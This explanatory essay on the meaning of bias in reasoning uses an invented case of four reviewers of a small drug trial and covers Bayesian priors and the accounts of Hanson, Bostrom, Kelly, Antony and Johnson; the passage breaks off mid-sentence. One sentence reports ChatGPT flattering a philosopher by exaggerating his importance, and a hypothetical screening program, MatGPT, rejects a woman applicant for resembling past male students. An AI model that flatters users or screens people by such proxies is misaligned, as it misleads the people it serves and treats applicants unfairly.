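# What counts as bias in reasoning: distorting the facts of a case, holding an opinion, conveying false certainty and urging ignorance

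## Four complaints that the word "bias" can carry

Bias is a tendency of a person, method or institution to favor some answers over others. In everyday English the word is usually an accusation. Psychologists, statisticians, philosophers and lawyers also use it, but in different senses. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, survey the psychological research and warn at the start that the word "means many things to many people". Some of the psychologists they cover treat a bias as obviously irrational, and others treat it as rational.

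An invented case helps separate four things people mean by an accusation of bias. Suppose researchers have tested 100 remedies of a certain kind in large trials, and 5 of them worked. Someone then runs a small trial of another remedy of the same kind, giving it to 20 patients and a placebo (a dummy treatment) to 20 others. The remedy group does better on the measure chosen in advance, so the trial is positive. Four reviewers report on the trial.

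- Ames writes that the patients improved only on a measure that the researchers picked after seeing the results. This is false.
- Boyd describes the trial correctly and writes that the remedy probably does not work.
- Cole describes the trial correctly and writes that the remedy certainly does not work.
- Dunn describes the trial correctly and writes that nobody can know whether the remedy works.

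The company that makes the remedy could call every one of them biased, and it would sound like the same grievance four times over.

Against Ames, the complaint is about the facts of this one trial. The researchers wrote down their measure beforehand, and anyone who looks up the plan can see that Ames got it wrong. Her opinion of such remedies doesn't come into it. Nor would it help her if the remedy turned out to be useless, since her sentence about the measure would still be false. (A subtler Ames would have written nothing false and left out the placebo group. That is harder to complain about, because every report leaves something out. Hahn and Harris quote the psychologist Macdougall, who in 1906 took selective attention to be the normal condition of any mind. He saved his worry for "bias of the second order", the distorted evaluation of whatever a person has selected.)

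Boyd has no such fact to correct. The complaint against him is that he came with a view. The company will say that he made up his mind before he opened the file and is judging its remedy by other people's failures. He did bring in the hundred earlier trials. But Levine, in *don’t confuse bias and judgment*, thinks that people too easily treat taking a position as a sign of bias. For Levine, who works on civic education at Tufts University, a bias shows that someone has failed at something, such as seeing the whole picture or weighing the evidence properly. By that standard, the company would have to show where Boyd failed. Someone who thinks that a reviewer should judge each trial purely on its own results would say that he failed by mentioning the other hundred.

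Cole differs from Boyd by one word, "certainly". She leans the same way on the same evidence, and she may well be right about the remedy, but people can object to the strength of her claim. Five remedies of this kind did work, so the record doesn't justify "certainly", and the new trial, if anything, suggests that this one works. Even someone who shares her low opinion of the remedy can make this complaint. It would also apply to a reviewer who wrote "certainly works" on the basis of forty patients.

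Dunn's claim that "nobody can know" is much stronger than "I don't know", even though he looks like the least biased of the four because he takes no side. It is a claim about what anyone could conclude from the evidence, and a reader who believes it will set aside both the hundred earlier trials and the new one. Because of this claim, the company can complain that Dunn ignored its positive result, and a sceptic can complain that he ignored ninety-five failures.

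Three of the reviewers could satisfy their critics in fairly clear ways. Ames would have to correct a factual error, Cole to change an adverb, and Dunn to say which way the evidence points. It is much less clear how Boyd could satisfy his critics, other than by having no view at all.

### The accusation and the neutral word

The word "bias" causes trouble partly because it also has a harmless meaning. In *Good bias*, the psychologist Stafford says that people use the word far more often than they define it, and that most discussions assume bias is bad without ever saying what it is. Merriam-Webster's entry for *bias* includes both meanings. One sense is "a personal and sometimes unreasoned judgment", with "prejudice" as the synonym. Another is "bent, tendency", and the example is David Bowie recalling a school that gave him "a strong bias toward art".

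The harmless meaning is closer to the word's original sense. In his series *A Word About Evidence*, the Oxford clinical pharmacologist Aronson traces the word to the middle of the 16th century, when a bias was a slanting line. Players of bowls then used it for the lopsided shape that makes a bowl run in a curve. The sense of prejudice grew out of the game, and statisticians adopted the word only around 1900, to mean a systematic distortion of an expected result.

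Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, uses a coin to make the same distinction. A slightly bent coin is biased because it lands more often with the hollow side up. There is nothing wrong with the coin itself, and stage magicians often use such coins, but it is wrong to bet with one against people who assume it is fair.

Boyd is biased in the way the coin is. If he sees another small positive trial of a similar remedy, he will probably doubt that one too. He could admit this and still deny that he has prejudged anything. So an accuser who shows that Boyd has this tendency still has to show what is wrong with it, and people often skip that step.

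Philosophers disagree about how deep the split between the two meanings goes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, Thomas Kelly accepts both a pejorative and a non-pejorative sense and explains each as a systematic departure from a norm or standard. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense.

### Evidence, and degrees of belief

Evidence about the remedy is anything that makes it more or less probable that the remedy works, so both the new trial and the record of the hundred earlier trials are evidence. The forty patients, the placebo group, the chosen measure and the result are particulars, meaning facts of the single case in hand. "Remedies of this kind seldom work" is a principle, meaning a general claim that covers many cases and rests on evidence from them. Ames was wrong about the particulars, while Boyd relied on the principle.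 Which facts count as particulars depends on the case being judged, since the facts of each earlier trial were particulars when that trial was reviewed.

A credence is a strength of belief written as a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 percent confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences should obey the rules of probability, so a reviewer's credence that the remedy works and her credence that it doesn't should add up to 1. Boyd's "probably does not work" means his credence that it works is below 0.5, so 0.4 and 0.02 both fit. Cole's "certainly" means hers is 0, or so close that the difference doesn't matter. Dunn's sentence gives no number and barely indicates one.

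A prior is a person's credence before taking some piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. Doctors routinely start from a prior. According to *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, about 2.5 percent of people over 40 in south India have the most common form of glaucoma. A patient of that age who walks into a general eye clinic there has a 2.5 percent probability of the disease before the doctor asks any questions. Boyd can treat the remedy the same way. Since 5 of 100 worked, he starts at 0.05 before looking at the trial.

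The rules of probability don't require him to start there. Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who study how credences should change with evidence, disagree about which priors are allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is coherent, which at a minimum means that it obeys those rules. Objective Bayesians also want "freedom from bias", which they take to mean, roughly, that people should spread their credence evenly over the possibilities unless they have a reason not to. Ninety-five failures in a hundred would seem to be such a reason, so even objective Bayesians need not require Boyd to start at fifty-fifty.

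How much the new trial should change his belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a positive result if the remedy works, divided by the probability of a positive result if it doesn't. For medical tests, *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (2019) defines it as how many times more, or less, likely a result is in people with the disease than in people without it. A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't support either answer, and higher ratios mean stronger support for the remedy. Small trials usually have lower ratios than large ones, because they miss more of the remedies that work but produce false positives by chance about as often.

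*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (2020) gives the example of a patient who has a 40 percent probability of disease and then tests positive on a test with a likelihood ratio of 10. The result multiplies the odds of disease by 10, from 2 to 3 up to 20 to 3, which is a probability of about 87 percent (the paper uses a ruler on a chart and gets 85). For a patient who starts at 1 percent, the same result raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, or about 9 percent. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still reach very different conclusions, because they started with very different probabilities.

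Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements come true. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events given a 30 percent probability happen in the long run. Judging calibration takes many statements, so a single report is a poor test of it. Had Cole written "certainly does not work" about each of the earlier hundred remedies, five of those statements would have been false. Good calibration also doesn't show much insight. A reviewer who gave all hundred a 5 percent chance of working would have matched the record exactly without being able to tell one remedy from another.

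That leaves the person who takes neither side. To suspend judgment is to consider a question and neither believe nor disbelieve an answer. This takes more than having no belief, and many philosophers seem to agree, according to Friedman (2015) in *Why Suspend Judging?*. A rock has no beliefs about the remedy, but nobody would call it neutral, as McGrath points out in *Being Neutral*. A later paper by Friedman describes suspension as the "maybe" or "I can't say" option.

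McGrath also distinguishes ways of being neutral that other philosophers lump together. In McGrath's stricter usage, suspending judgment means putting it off. For example, a patient with suspicious spots on her skin has decent reason to think them harmless, but she waits to decide because the results of a definitive test are due in a few days. Agnosticism, for McGrath, is a settled neutral attitude, and only the strength of a person's present position on the question can justify it. A fifth reviewer who wrote "I will wait for a large trial" would be suspending judgment in McGrath's sense. Dunn may be doing the same in private, but in his report he also tells everyone else that the question is open.

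People can also suspend judgment from bad motives. McGrath imagines a politician who suspends judgment on climate change, perhaps without realising why, to avoid feeling pressure to act against donors' wishes. So taking no side doesn't by itself clear someone of bias.

### Forming a belief and expressing it

The company sees only the reviewers' reports. People often confuse whether a reviewer formed a belief badly with whether the reviewer expressed it misleadingly in the report.

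Cole could have written the same report, word for word, for two different reasons. She may have gone through the record carefully and privately think that the remedy has some small chance, but write "certainly" because she believes editors like a firm sentence. In that case, she formed her belief well and misled her readers about it. Or she may have missed the five successes and really be certain, in which case she was candid, and the fault lies in how she became so sure.

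Ames could likewise be a liar who knows what the plan said, or an honest reader who mixed up two documents. Medical researchers tend to care less about which. Aronson, in a later instalment of the same series, proposes to define a bias in research as "a systematic distortion" that makes people overestimate or underestimate an effect. On this definition it can enter when researchers collect or interpret their data, and equally when they present or discuss them. (One false sentence is not yet systematic, so anyone who holds to this definition would want to know whether Ames does it regularly.)

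Suppose Boyd, by contrast, loathes the company and would have doubted anything it made. He formed his belief badly, but he might still write a sentence that the record supports, and nothing on the page would reveal how he formed it. Levine allows that a person can reach the right judgment despite being biased, and that showing the bias doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

True statements can also mislead. Antony grants that most women probably value family over career. But when this claim is offered to explain why elite universities have so few women scientists, it suggests that women's preferences are different by nature. Listeners infer this because they take the claim as an explanation, even though the speaker doesn't assert it. The claim also draws attention away from the social conditions that force women, and not men, to choose.

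Similarly, in the remedy case, an editor asks what the new trial found, and a reviewer answers, "Ninety-five of a hundred such remedies have failed." The answer is true, and the reviewer's credence about the remedy may be reasonable, but the editor concludes that the trial came out negative.

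## Bias as systematic departure from a norm

When the company calls a reviewer biased, it means the reviewer has done something wrong. But reviewers also make mistakes that nobody would call bias, such as misplacing a decimal point or mixing up two patients. Anyone who defines bias as a fault therefore has to say which faults count.

### Avoidable systematic error

Robin Hanson, the economist who founded the blog *Overcoming Bias*, once defined bias as "just avoidable systematic error." *What exactly is bias?*, a post on the blog that seems to date from late 2006, when the blog was new, quotes this definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom almost certainly wrote the post, since readers credit him with a companion post, *Towards a typology of bias*.

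A misplaced decimal point doesn't count as bias under this definition because it isn't "systematic". Slips like that make a remedy look better about as often as they make it look worse. Both of Bostrom's objections are to the word "avoidable", not to "systematic".

Bostrom imagines a woman who rates herself above average at most things without much specific evidence, and who has never heard that people in general overrate themselves. She could have avoided the error only in the sense that she lacked information she could have obtained. If that is enough for bias, then Socrates was biased simply because he knew no evolutionary theory, neuroscience or physics. Bostrom thinks this stretches the word too far.

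Suppose the woman then reads about overconfidence but, for deep psychological reasons, still can't give up the flattering picture. Her error is now unavoidable, so it is no longer a bias under Hanson's definition. Bostrom says it still is one, and it's hard to disagree.

The Socrates objection is weaker than it looks. If "avoidable" means avoidable with information within the person's reach, Hanson can call the woman biased but not Socrates, because she could have read a psychology book and he could not have read Darwin. Bostrom seems to need this reading too, because *Towards a typology of bias* lists "avoidable ignorance" as one source of bias, and its example is ignorance of the basic findings of evolutionary psychology. But narrowing the word strengthens the other objection. The fewer errors count as avoidable, the more people count as unbiased merely because they cannot correct their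 errors, and someone who cannot correct an error is if anything more clearly biased than someone who would drop it on being told. Whether a person could have avoided an error matters for how much to blame them, but it is a poor test of whether they are biased.

### A push that is not a reason

Bostrom's own tentative proposal leaves out avoidability. In *What exactly is bias?* he suggests that people are biased when a "non-rational factor" consistently pushes their beliefs about a subject in the same direction. Such a factor is roughly anything that influences a belief without being a reason to hold it, such as a wish to impress people. If Boyd doubts the remedy because he loathes the company, his loathing is a non-rational factor, but the ninety-five earlier failures are not, because they are reasons to doubt it.

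On this definition, error is neither sufficient nor necessary for bias. Someone who relies on a false general assumption that her evidence made plausible can be wrong repeatedly, always in the same direction, without being biased. A bias can also lead someone to true beliefs. Suppose the woman's high opinion of herself comes from a psychological mechanism that evolved to signal her worth to others, and she really is above average at most things. Her beliefs are then accurate, but she has no evidence for them and would have believed the same things if she had been mediocre. Checking her self-ratings against the facts would not reveal this bias.

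A run of one-sided errors is therefore some evidence of bias, but Bostrom calls such evidence inconclusive. The definition is hard to use because a critic must also find out what caused the errors. The company has Boyd's report, for example, but the report doesn't include his motives.

Commenters on the post also disagreed about what counts as a push in one direction. One argued that laziness can be a bias, as when someone avoids articles about science only because one bored him long ago. The same commenter thought that self-deception works largely by making people lazy about gathering facts that might correct them. Another replied that general laziness makes beliefs less accurate all round, and that this isn't bias. The two cases do seem different, because a self-deceiver's laziness protects a particular belief, while a generally lazy reviewer may be too hopeful about one remedy and too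 gloomy about the next.

The later typology sorts biases by source. Some arise because beliefs serve purposes other than tracking the truth, such as making a good impression, and Bostrom considers these the most typical. Others come from the mind's limits and quirks, including rules of thumb that sacrifice accuracy for speed. Avoidable ignorance is the doubtful category, since he admits that it is not sharply distinct from simple error. He adds a category for statements, misrepresentation, in which a person or organization systematically misstates its real beliefs. This would cover Cole if she habitually writes "certainly" only to please editors.

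Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, distinguished biases from mistakes more strictly. He defined a cognitive bias as an obstacle to truth that comes from the way human minds are built, rather than from the difficulty of getting information or from limited computing power. A mistake comes from something a person has learned, such as a false belief picked up from a parent, and is much easier to correct once noticed. For example, Plato's belief that philosophers would make better kings was a bias if it came from an evolved human instinct for self-promotion, but a mistake if it came from his father teaching him that everyone has a duty to promote their own profession.

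By Yudkowsky's definition, Socrates clearly has no cognitive bias. But the definition also excludes errors that people absorb from their culture, so a judge who distrusts an ethnic group only because everyone around her does would not have one either. That may be a reasonable way to define a subject for psychologists, and Yudkowsky says plainly that he isn't defining the everyday word "bias", which would cover the judge.

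### Kelly's account, part by part

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly describes bias as a "systematic departure" from "a norm or standard of correctness". Philosophers call this the norm-theoretic account. Under this definition, a bias need not be avoidable or have any particular kind of cause.

A norm here is a standard that people ought to meet. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, explains that Kelly's account covers moral and practical norms as well as epistemic ones, which govern belief. One epistemic norm is to believe in accordance with the evidence. Someone breaks it by reasoning her way to the conclusion she wants or by taking care not to find things out. In Johnson's example, a woman called Mary applies to graduate school in mathematics. Evaluators who disregard her exceptional grades break the norm about evidence, and evaluators who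 won't consider her because they don't respect women break a moral norm. On Kelly's account, all of these people are biased.

The norm has to be genuine, which means that it binds people and isn't just a custom. So to show that Boyd is biased in the critical sense, the company has to name a genuine norm that he broke. It might propose "judge every trial purely on its own results". If that norm is genuine, Boyd breaks it whenever he brings up the other hundred trials, and if it isn't, the company has to find another. Kelly's definition can't determine which norms are genuine, but it helps explain why people who accept different norms so readily call each other biased.

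People sometimes have excellent reasons to fall short of a norm. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse describes a basketball referee who learns that terrorists will murder his family unless he fixes a championship game. If he fixes it, he is biased in the full critical sense, although morality and reason require him to do it. So proof that someone was biased isn't proof that they should have acted differently. Kelly makes a similar claim about belief in the lecture abstract *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*. He holds that rationality sometimes requires a person to be biased, in which case they can avoid bias only by being irrational.

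The word "systematic" distinguishes bias from bad luck and incompetence. A criminal court aims to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but as Public Discourse points out, it will sometimes fail because of misjudgments or faulty evidence. Those failures need not involve bias, but they do if they follow a pattern because the judge thinks defendants of a certain race are probably guilty. Kelly also describes an incompetent referee, an example that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses in its review of the book. When a defender steps into an attacker's path, this referee penalizes one or the other at random, and does so for both teams, so he isn't biased.

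A person can be biased without a long record of departing from a norm. According to the publisher's summary of his book, Kelly understands people's biases as dispositions, or standing tendencies, to depart from norms, and he thinks that quite different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. A referee who would favor the home team is biased before his first game, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Once he starts work, even a single call is biased if it comes from that tendency.

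By this definition, Ames's one false sentence about the trial is biased if she tends to misreport trials of remedies she dislikes. It is only an error if she mixed up two documents and could as easily have made a mistake that favored the company.

Kelly's account also covers a woman who rates herself more highly than her evidence supports but happens to be right. Her beliefs are true, so she meets the standard of truth. Kelly still counts her as biased because she breaks the norm of following the evidence and would go on breaking it.

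### Biased processes and biased outcomes

Her case shows that a biased process can have an unbiased result. Public Discourse gives another example. A pollster who wants to know what Americans think interviews a thousand people, all from one small city in central California. That is a biased way to choose people, but unknown to the pollster, the city matches the national population perfectly, so there is nothing wrong with the sample. The pollster would still be foolish to use the method again in another city.

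Kelly also allows the reverse, in which an unbiased process has a biased outcome. The Public Discourse review illustrates this with a philosopher who asks ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of his work and gets one that exaggerates his importance. The example isn't very convincing, because a chatbot may well tend to flatter, in which case the process was biased too.

Suppose an editor has no time to read all hundred earlier trials and draws ten at random. Every trial has the same chance of being drawn, so the process favors no answer. Yet about 8 percent of such draws will include at least two of the five successes. An editor who gets one of these draws will think remedies of this kind work at least four times as often as they do.

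Such a sample is biased even though it was drawn fairly. One could object that it is only unlucky, since chance produced it and the next draw would probably look different, but anyone who relies on these ten trials will go wrong in the same direction. *Towards a typology of bias* defines a body of data as biased if the most straightforward interpretation of it gives a systematically misleading picture. Kelly can call the sample biased and the drawing fair because he thinks that many different kinds of thing can be biased, including people, samples and methods, and that none of them is more fundamental than the rest.

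A process can be unbiased even when its parts are biased. In an adversarial trial, each lawyer argues for only one side, and the Public Discourse review suggests that this makes an unbiased verdict more likely, provided that everyone follows the agreed rules. Even if the company proved that all its reviewers were biased, it would still have to show that the editor who read all four reports reached a biased decision.

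### Departures that don't look like bias

Johnson mentions a speaker who consistently pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". This is a systematic departure from a norm, but nobody would call it a bias. Kelly raises the same difficulty for his own view, using people who always mispronounce certain words or keep making the same mistake in long division, and he finds some force in these examples.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds cases that are harder to dismiss, such as a person who regularly commits a logical fallacy like affirming the consequent. In the remedy case, she would argue that if the remedy works, the trial will be positive, and the trial was positive, so the remedy works. This doesn't follow, because a useless remedy can do well by chance. Kelly's critic says that people who reason like this are making mistakes but are not biased on that account. That sounds right if she commits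 the fallacy about everything, since it will lead her to both welcome and unwelcome conclusions, but less right if she commits it only when she reviews medical trials. The fallacy then always favors the remedy, and a patient who took a useless one might well call her biased.

The same critic describes a referee who consistently misunderstands a rule. When a defender moves sideways into the path of the player with the ball, the foul is on the defender, but this referee always calls it on the player with the ball. He makes this mistake equally often against both teams. On Kelly's account he is biased because he departs from the rules systematically, while the critic thinks he is merely incompetent.

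Whether someone is biased often depends on which two parties one compares. The referee in this example favors neither team, but he always favors defenders over attackers. A player who relies on driving to the basket could reasonably say that the referee is biased against players like him.

That answer doesn't work for Vince Lombardi, who coached the Green Bay Packers. One of his players, Forrest Gregg, said Lombardi treated everyone the same, just like dogs. If there is a moral norm to treat people with respect, Lombardi broke it systematically, yet he seems to have favored nobody. Kelly himself writes of an "unbiased jerk" in his book, which his critic finds puzzling because Kelly holds the norm-theoretic account.

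The hardest cases involve misleading evidence. Suppose journals had published all five successes but only fifteen of the ninety-five failures, and a newcomer called Egan knows only the published trials. Egan sees 5 successes in 20, so she starts with a credence of 0.25 that the next remedy works, which is five times the actual success rate. She will be too hopeful about one remedy after another, even though she is reasoning as she should from the evidence she has.

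According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly would call Egan biased because he counts truth or accuracy as a norm and she systematically misses it. Kelly likewise says in his lecture that a person's social environment can make her biased even if her own mind is working impeccably. The reviewer disagrees, arguing that people long ago weren't biased when they believed the sun went round the earth, because they had evidence for it. On this view, believers aim at truth, but the norm they are bound by is to fit their beliefs to their evidence. Kelly could then drop the norm of truth and keep the rest of his account.

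Kelly would do well to drop this verdict. If systematically missing the truth were enough for bias, Socrates would be biased about the heavens through no fault in his thinking. The verdict is more tempting for someone who grew up on propaganda, whom most people would call biased even if she had never had access to anything else. But Kelly already has another way to describe such cases, since he allows that data can be biased. The published record is biased, and Egan's beliefs have the same slant because she trusts it. She needs to see the eighty missing trials, since reasoning more carefully would not help.

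### Kelly's reply: an explication, not an analysis

Kelly replies to the mispronunciation and long-division cases that he is offering what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, not necessary and sufficient conditions for every use of the word "bias". An explication replaces a messy everyday concept with a more exact one that serves theory better, even if the two don't match perfectly. Kelly wants to capture the important notion "in the vicinity" of the ordinary one, even if the result "departs at the margins from ordinary usage". Zoologists did something similar when they stopped counting whales as fish. Ordinary speakers had to give up a classification but got a better account of animals.

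Kelly's critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that logical fallacies are not marginal cases. We criticize people for invalid arguments, the critic argues, and criticism is what separates Kelly's pejorative sense of bias from the harmless one. So the critic rejects a reply Kelly might make, that the rules of logic are only standards of correctness, like the even chances of a fair coin, and that people who break them are biased in the harmless sense.

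How far an explication may stray from ordinary usage depends on what the theorist gains by it. Johnson says much the same when she ties an explication's success to the theorist's aims. For "girdle", the reply seems good enough, since it matters very little whether that speaker counts as biased. The departure from ordinary usage is harder to justify for the referee and Lombardi. People call a referee biased largely to distinguish him from one who doesn't know the rules. They want the ignorant referee taught the rules and the biased one, who may already know them perfectly, removed. If both count as biased, the word no longer marks that difference, and it's hard to see what Kelly gains. So the explication reply isn't sufficient by itself.

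But Kelly also observes that many departures from norms are departures from symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. A college that treats equally qualified applicants differently because of their race violates this requirement, but a judge who convicts on overwhelming evidence and acquits on weak evidence does not, because the cases differ in a way that matters. If bias in the critical sense required unequal treatment of this kind, the "girdle" speaker and Lombardi would no longer count as biased. The referee who misunderstands the rules would be fair between teams and unfair between attackers and defenders, which seems about right.

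But the condition would exclude some people whom psychologists call biased. The woman who overrates herself would still count, since she judges herself more kindly than she judges others on the same sort of evidence. If Cole were too sure about everything, however, and wrote "certainly works" as readily as "certainly does not work", she would treat like cases alike and favor no answer, so her overconfidence wouldn't be a bias. Kelly claims only that many departures take the form of unequal treatment, and anyone who wants to call this Cole biased can't claim more than that.

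### Is there a harmless sense?

Kelly also has to deal with biases that don't seem to break any genuine norm. In one of Johnson's examples, from vision science, the human visual system interprets shading as if light came from above, so flat shaded circles on a page look like bumps and hollows. This is misleading for the page, but it works well in a world with the sun overhead. Vision scientists call it a bias without meaning that anything is wrong with it.

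Kelly's solution is to put such biases under his non-pejorative sense of the word. Johnson explains that Kelly connects this sense to the pejorative one through symmetry. In both, something treats like cases differently, but sometimes that is the right thing to do. The traditional illustration is Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands halfway between two identical bales of hay. If it treated them alike, it would starve. A donkey that always went to the left-hand bale would arguably have a bias, and would be better off because of it.

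Berker doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense, and argues that Kelly's distinction doesn't protect his account from the counterexamples. If there is no such sense, Kelly has two unattractive options. He has to say either that the visual system's assumption about light isn't a bias or that something is wrong with the visual system for making it.

*In Defense of Bias* (Kelly 2025) replies to Berker and two other commentators. It resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of "bias" is a misuse, and it offers a view of what a non-pejorative bias is. Johnson ties bias to evidence that fits several conclusions, and Kelly replies that many typical biases are not best understood that way. Kelly seems to have the better case about usage. People commonly call bent coins biased, and Antony goes further than Kelly by treating the neutral meaning as the fundamental one. A stage magician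 has no reason to use a fair coin, and people who call his coin biased are not finding fault with it. This is so even though, as someone on Berker's side could say and Kelly would agree, a bent coin counts as biased only against the standard people expect coins to meet.

Berker also objects to how Kelly uses the distinction against skepticism about the external world. The skeptic points out that if you were living in a simulation like the one in *The Matrix*, everything would look just as it does now, so your experience can't rule that out. Nearly everyone rejects the idea anyway. Kelly grants that we are biased against such hypotheses but says we can still know they are false, which he calls "biased knowing". Berker raises a dilemma for this view, and Kelly defends it in his reply.

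The idea that someone can know something without evidence faces a separate challenge. Kelly compares several thinkers who believe that pit bulls are dangerous, which he stipulates is true. One has no evidence and is simply biased. Another also lacks evidence, but the belief is innate because evolution favored creatures that had it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly holds that the second thinker's belief is no accident and can amount to knowledge.

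His critic replies with the example of a man called Truenorth, who has inherited a reliable inner compass but has no evidence that he has it. Friends blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north. He is right ten times out of ten, but nobody tells him the results. The critic says that even if Truenorth believes he is pointing north, he doesn't know it, because to him it feels like guessing. If this is right, a person can have a perfectly reliable leaning and still have no justification for what he believes.

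Unlike Truenorth, Boyd can point to a hundred trials, so the dispute about the word "bias" matters more to him than the dispute about knowledge. If Kelly is right that the word has a harmless sense, Boyd can say he is biased against remedies of this kind without admitting fault. If Berker is right, Boyd should reject the label until the company names a norm he has broken.

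## Bias as a neutral leaning that inference needs

Boyd had a low opinion of the remedy before he read the report of the new trial. If Antony and Johnson are right, nobody could have reviewed that trial without some leaning. They defend the functional account of bias, which defines bias by its function in reasoning and leaves open whether it performs that function well.

### Why evidence is not enough

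The argument for the account runs roughly as follows.

1. Any limited body of evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion.
2. People still settle on one conclusion, and they do so in a regular way, without picking at random.
3. So something other than the evidence must select among the conclusions.
4. Whatever does the selecting is a bias.

Philosophers call the condition in the opening premise underdetermination. Antony takes a strong version of it from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that infinitely many hypotheses are logically consistent with any finite set of data. For example, the record of a hundred trials with ninety-five failures fits the hypothesis that about one such remedy in twenty works. It fits equally well the hypothesis that such remedies mostly fail through the hundredth trial and always work after that. Nobody believes the second hypothesis, but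 no trial in the record contradicts it.

David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that we can't justify expecting the future to resemble the past by saying that nature doesn't usually change suddenly, because that argument already assumes that past experience is a guide to the future. According to Antony, Hume concluded that people must be born with this expectation, and that its only defense is practical, since things seem to go well when people follow it. Quine added other built-in preferences, such as one for simple hypotheses over complicated ones. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly inferred that children are born with something that limits which grammars they consider, because they master a language by the age of four although the speech they hear is compatible with many different grammars.

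Johnson defines biases as "non-evidential assumptions" that reduce the possible conclusions to a manageable number. Boyd's belief that such remedies seldom work doesn't fit this definition very well, because it rests on a hundred trials. His assumption that the new remedy will resemble the old ones fits better, because it doesn't come from the trials. But a reviewer who ignored the earlier trials would also be assuming something, that they are no guide to the new remedy, so the company can ask Boyd to change his assumption but not to judge the remedy without one.

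Johnson's main example is the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, which makes flat shaded circles look like bumps and hollows. The eye receives only a two-dimensional pattern of light, which many three-dimensional scenes could have produced. Johnson draws three: a flat page, a bump on the left with a hollow on the right, and the reverse. People see the bump on the left because their visual system assumes the light comes from above. They can't discover this assumption by looking inward, and vision scientists had to work it out.

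Johnson (2024), in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, suggests that a deep-sea creature whose light came from cracks in the seabed would have the opposite bias, and would see a hollow where people see a bump. Johnson also cites experiments in which training shifted adults' assumption about where light comes from, so even the human bias isn't completely fixed.

An example from computer science shows that evidence alone can't determine which general rule to infer. Suppose a program has to learn which remedies work from three yes-or-no facts: whether the remedy is a tablet, whether patients take it daily and whether it contains caffeine. These facts can combine in eight ways, so there are 256 possible rules for which combinations work. If the program learns the correct answers for five combinations, eight rules still fit. For each of the three remaining combinations, four of those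 rules predict success and four predict failure, so the program has learned nothing about cases it hasn't seen. Now suppose the programmer restricts it to rules that depend on a single fact, such as "tablets work and nothing else does". There are six such rules, and at most one can fit all five answers. If one does, it gives a definite prediction for each remaining combination, though the prediction may be false. Machine-learning researchers call such a restriction an inductive bias. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as whatever makes a program prefer one general rule to another, apart from the requirement that the rule fit the examples exactly. Gordon and desJardins, who quote this definition, widen it to any factor that influences which hypotheses a program considers or selects. They distinguish representational bias, which roughly concerns the rules a program can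 express, from procedural bias, which concerns how it searches through them.

Someone could accept all this and still object to step 4. It is hard to deny that something must select among the conclusions, but calling that thing "bias" is a proposal about how to use a word. Berker, who doubts that the word has a neutral sense, would presumably reject the proposal. Johnson openly offers her definition as an explication, as Kelly does with his. She thinks it is most useful for explaining what different kinds of prejudice have in common.

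### Four evaluators and one applicant

Johnson imagines several evaluators who reject Mary, the applicant in mathematics. Mr. T has written a series of books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract thinking. Ms. O sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary "just seems" less suitable, for reasons that she never spells out and couldn't defend if questioned. MatGPT is a program trained on the records of past students who went on to successful careers. Most of those students were men, and Mary doesn't resemble them closely enough.

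On the functional account, Mr. T, Ms. O and MatGPT have the same bias, because each infers that Mary is unsuitable from the fact that she is a woman, though neither that fact nor the rest of her file settles the matter. Mr. T does so through a belief, Ms. O through an unconscious association and MatGPT through a measure of similarity. If bias were a kind of belief, only Mr. T would clearly be biased. Asking evaluators about their opinions would reveal only Mr. T's bias.

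The differences also matter when someone tries to remove the bias. In her paper on disunity, Johnson discusses the assumption that men are dangerous. A person may have absorbed it through perception, by seeing many images of men with weapons, or may believe that men have a hidden nature that makes them violent. Showing people many peaceful men might correct the perceptual habit. It would do less to change the belief in a hidden nature, since anyone who holds it can say that the peaceful men have the same nature and haven't shown it yet. Johnson thinks argument and better explanations of men's behavior are more likely to change that belief. One person can have both biases, which may be why no single remedy for prejudice has worked very well.

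The account is less convincing about Dr. R, who judges applicants only by standardized test scores and deliberately avoids learning their gender. Mary has low scores, so Dr. R rejects her. Johnson says one could argue that this too is gender bias if women score lower, and are therefore shut out by Dr. R's method, because they have had less access to test preparation. She compares this to the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Something has clearly gone wrong, but it seems more accurate to say that the scores are biased and that Dr. R trusts them, much as Egan trusted a published record that left out most of the failures. Someone who wants to help Mary should look at the test and at who can afford to prepare for it.

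### The bias paradox

If all reasoning needs bias, it is no longer obvious what is wrong with Mr. T. He could say that his critics are biased too.

Antony ran into this problem in feminist philosophy and in 1993 named it the bias paradox. During the 1980s, as more women became academics, feminist historians, economists and biologists showed how men's dominance had distorted work in their fields. Some feminist philosophers went further and attacked the ideal of impartiality. They argued that every inquirer has a particular position in the world, and that privileged men had mistaken their own point of view for an impartial one. Antony noticed that the two complaints undermine each other. If impartiality is a bad ideal, it is hard to see what grounds anyone has for objecting to male partiality. Critics could still say that men had failed to notice their own point of view, but not that it had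 distorted anything.

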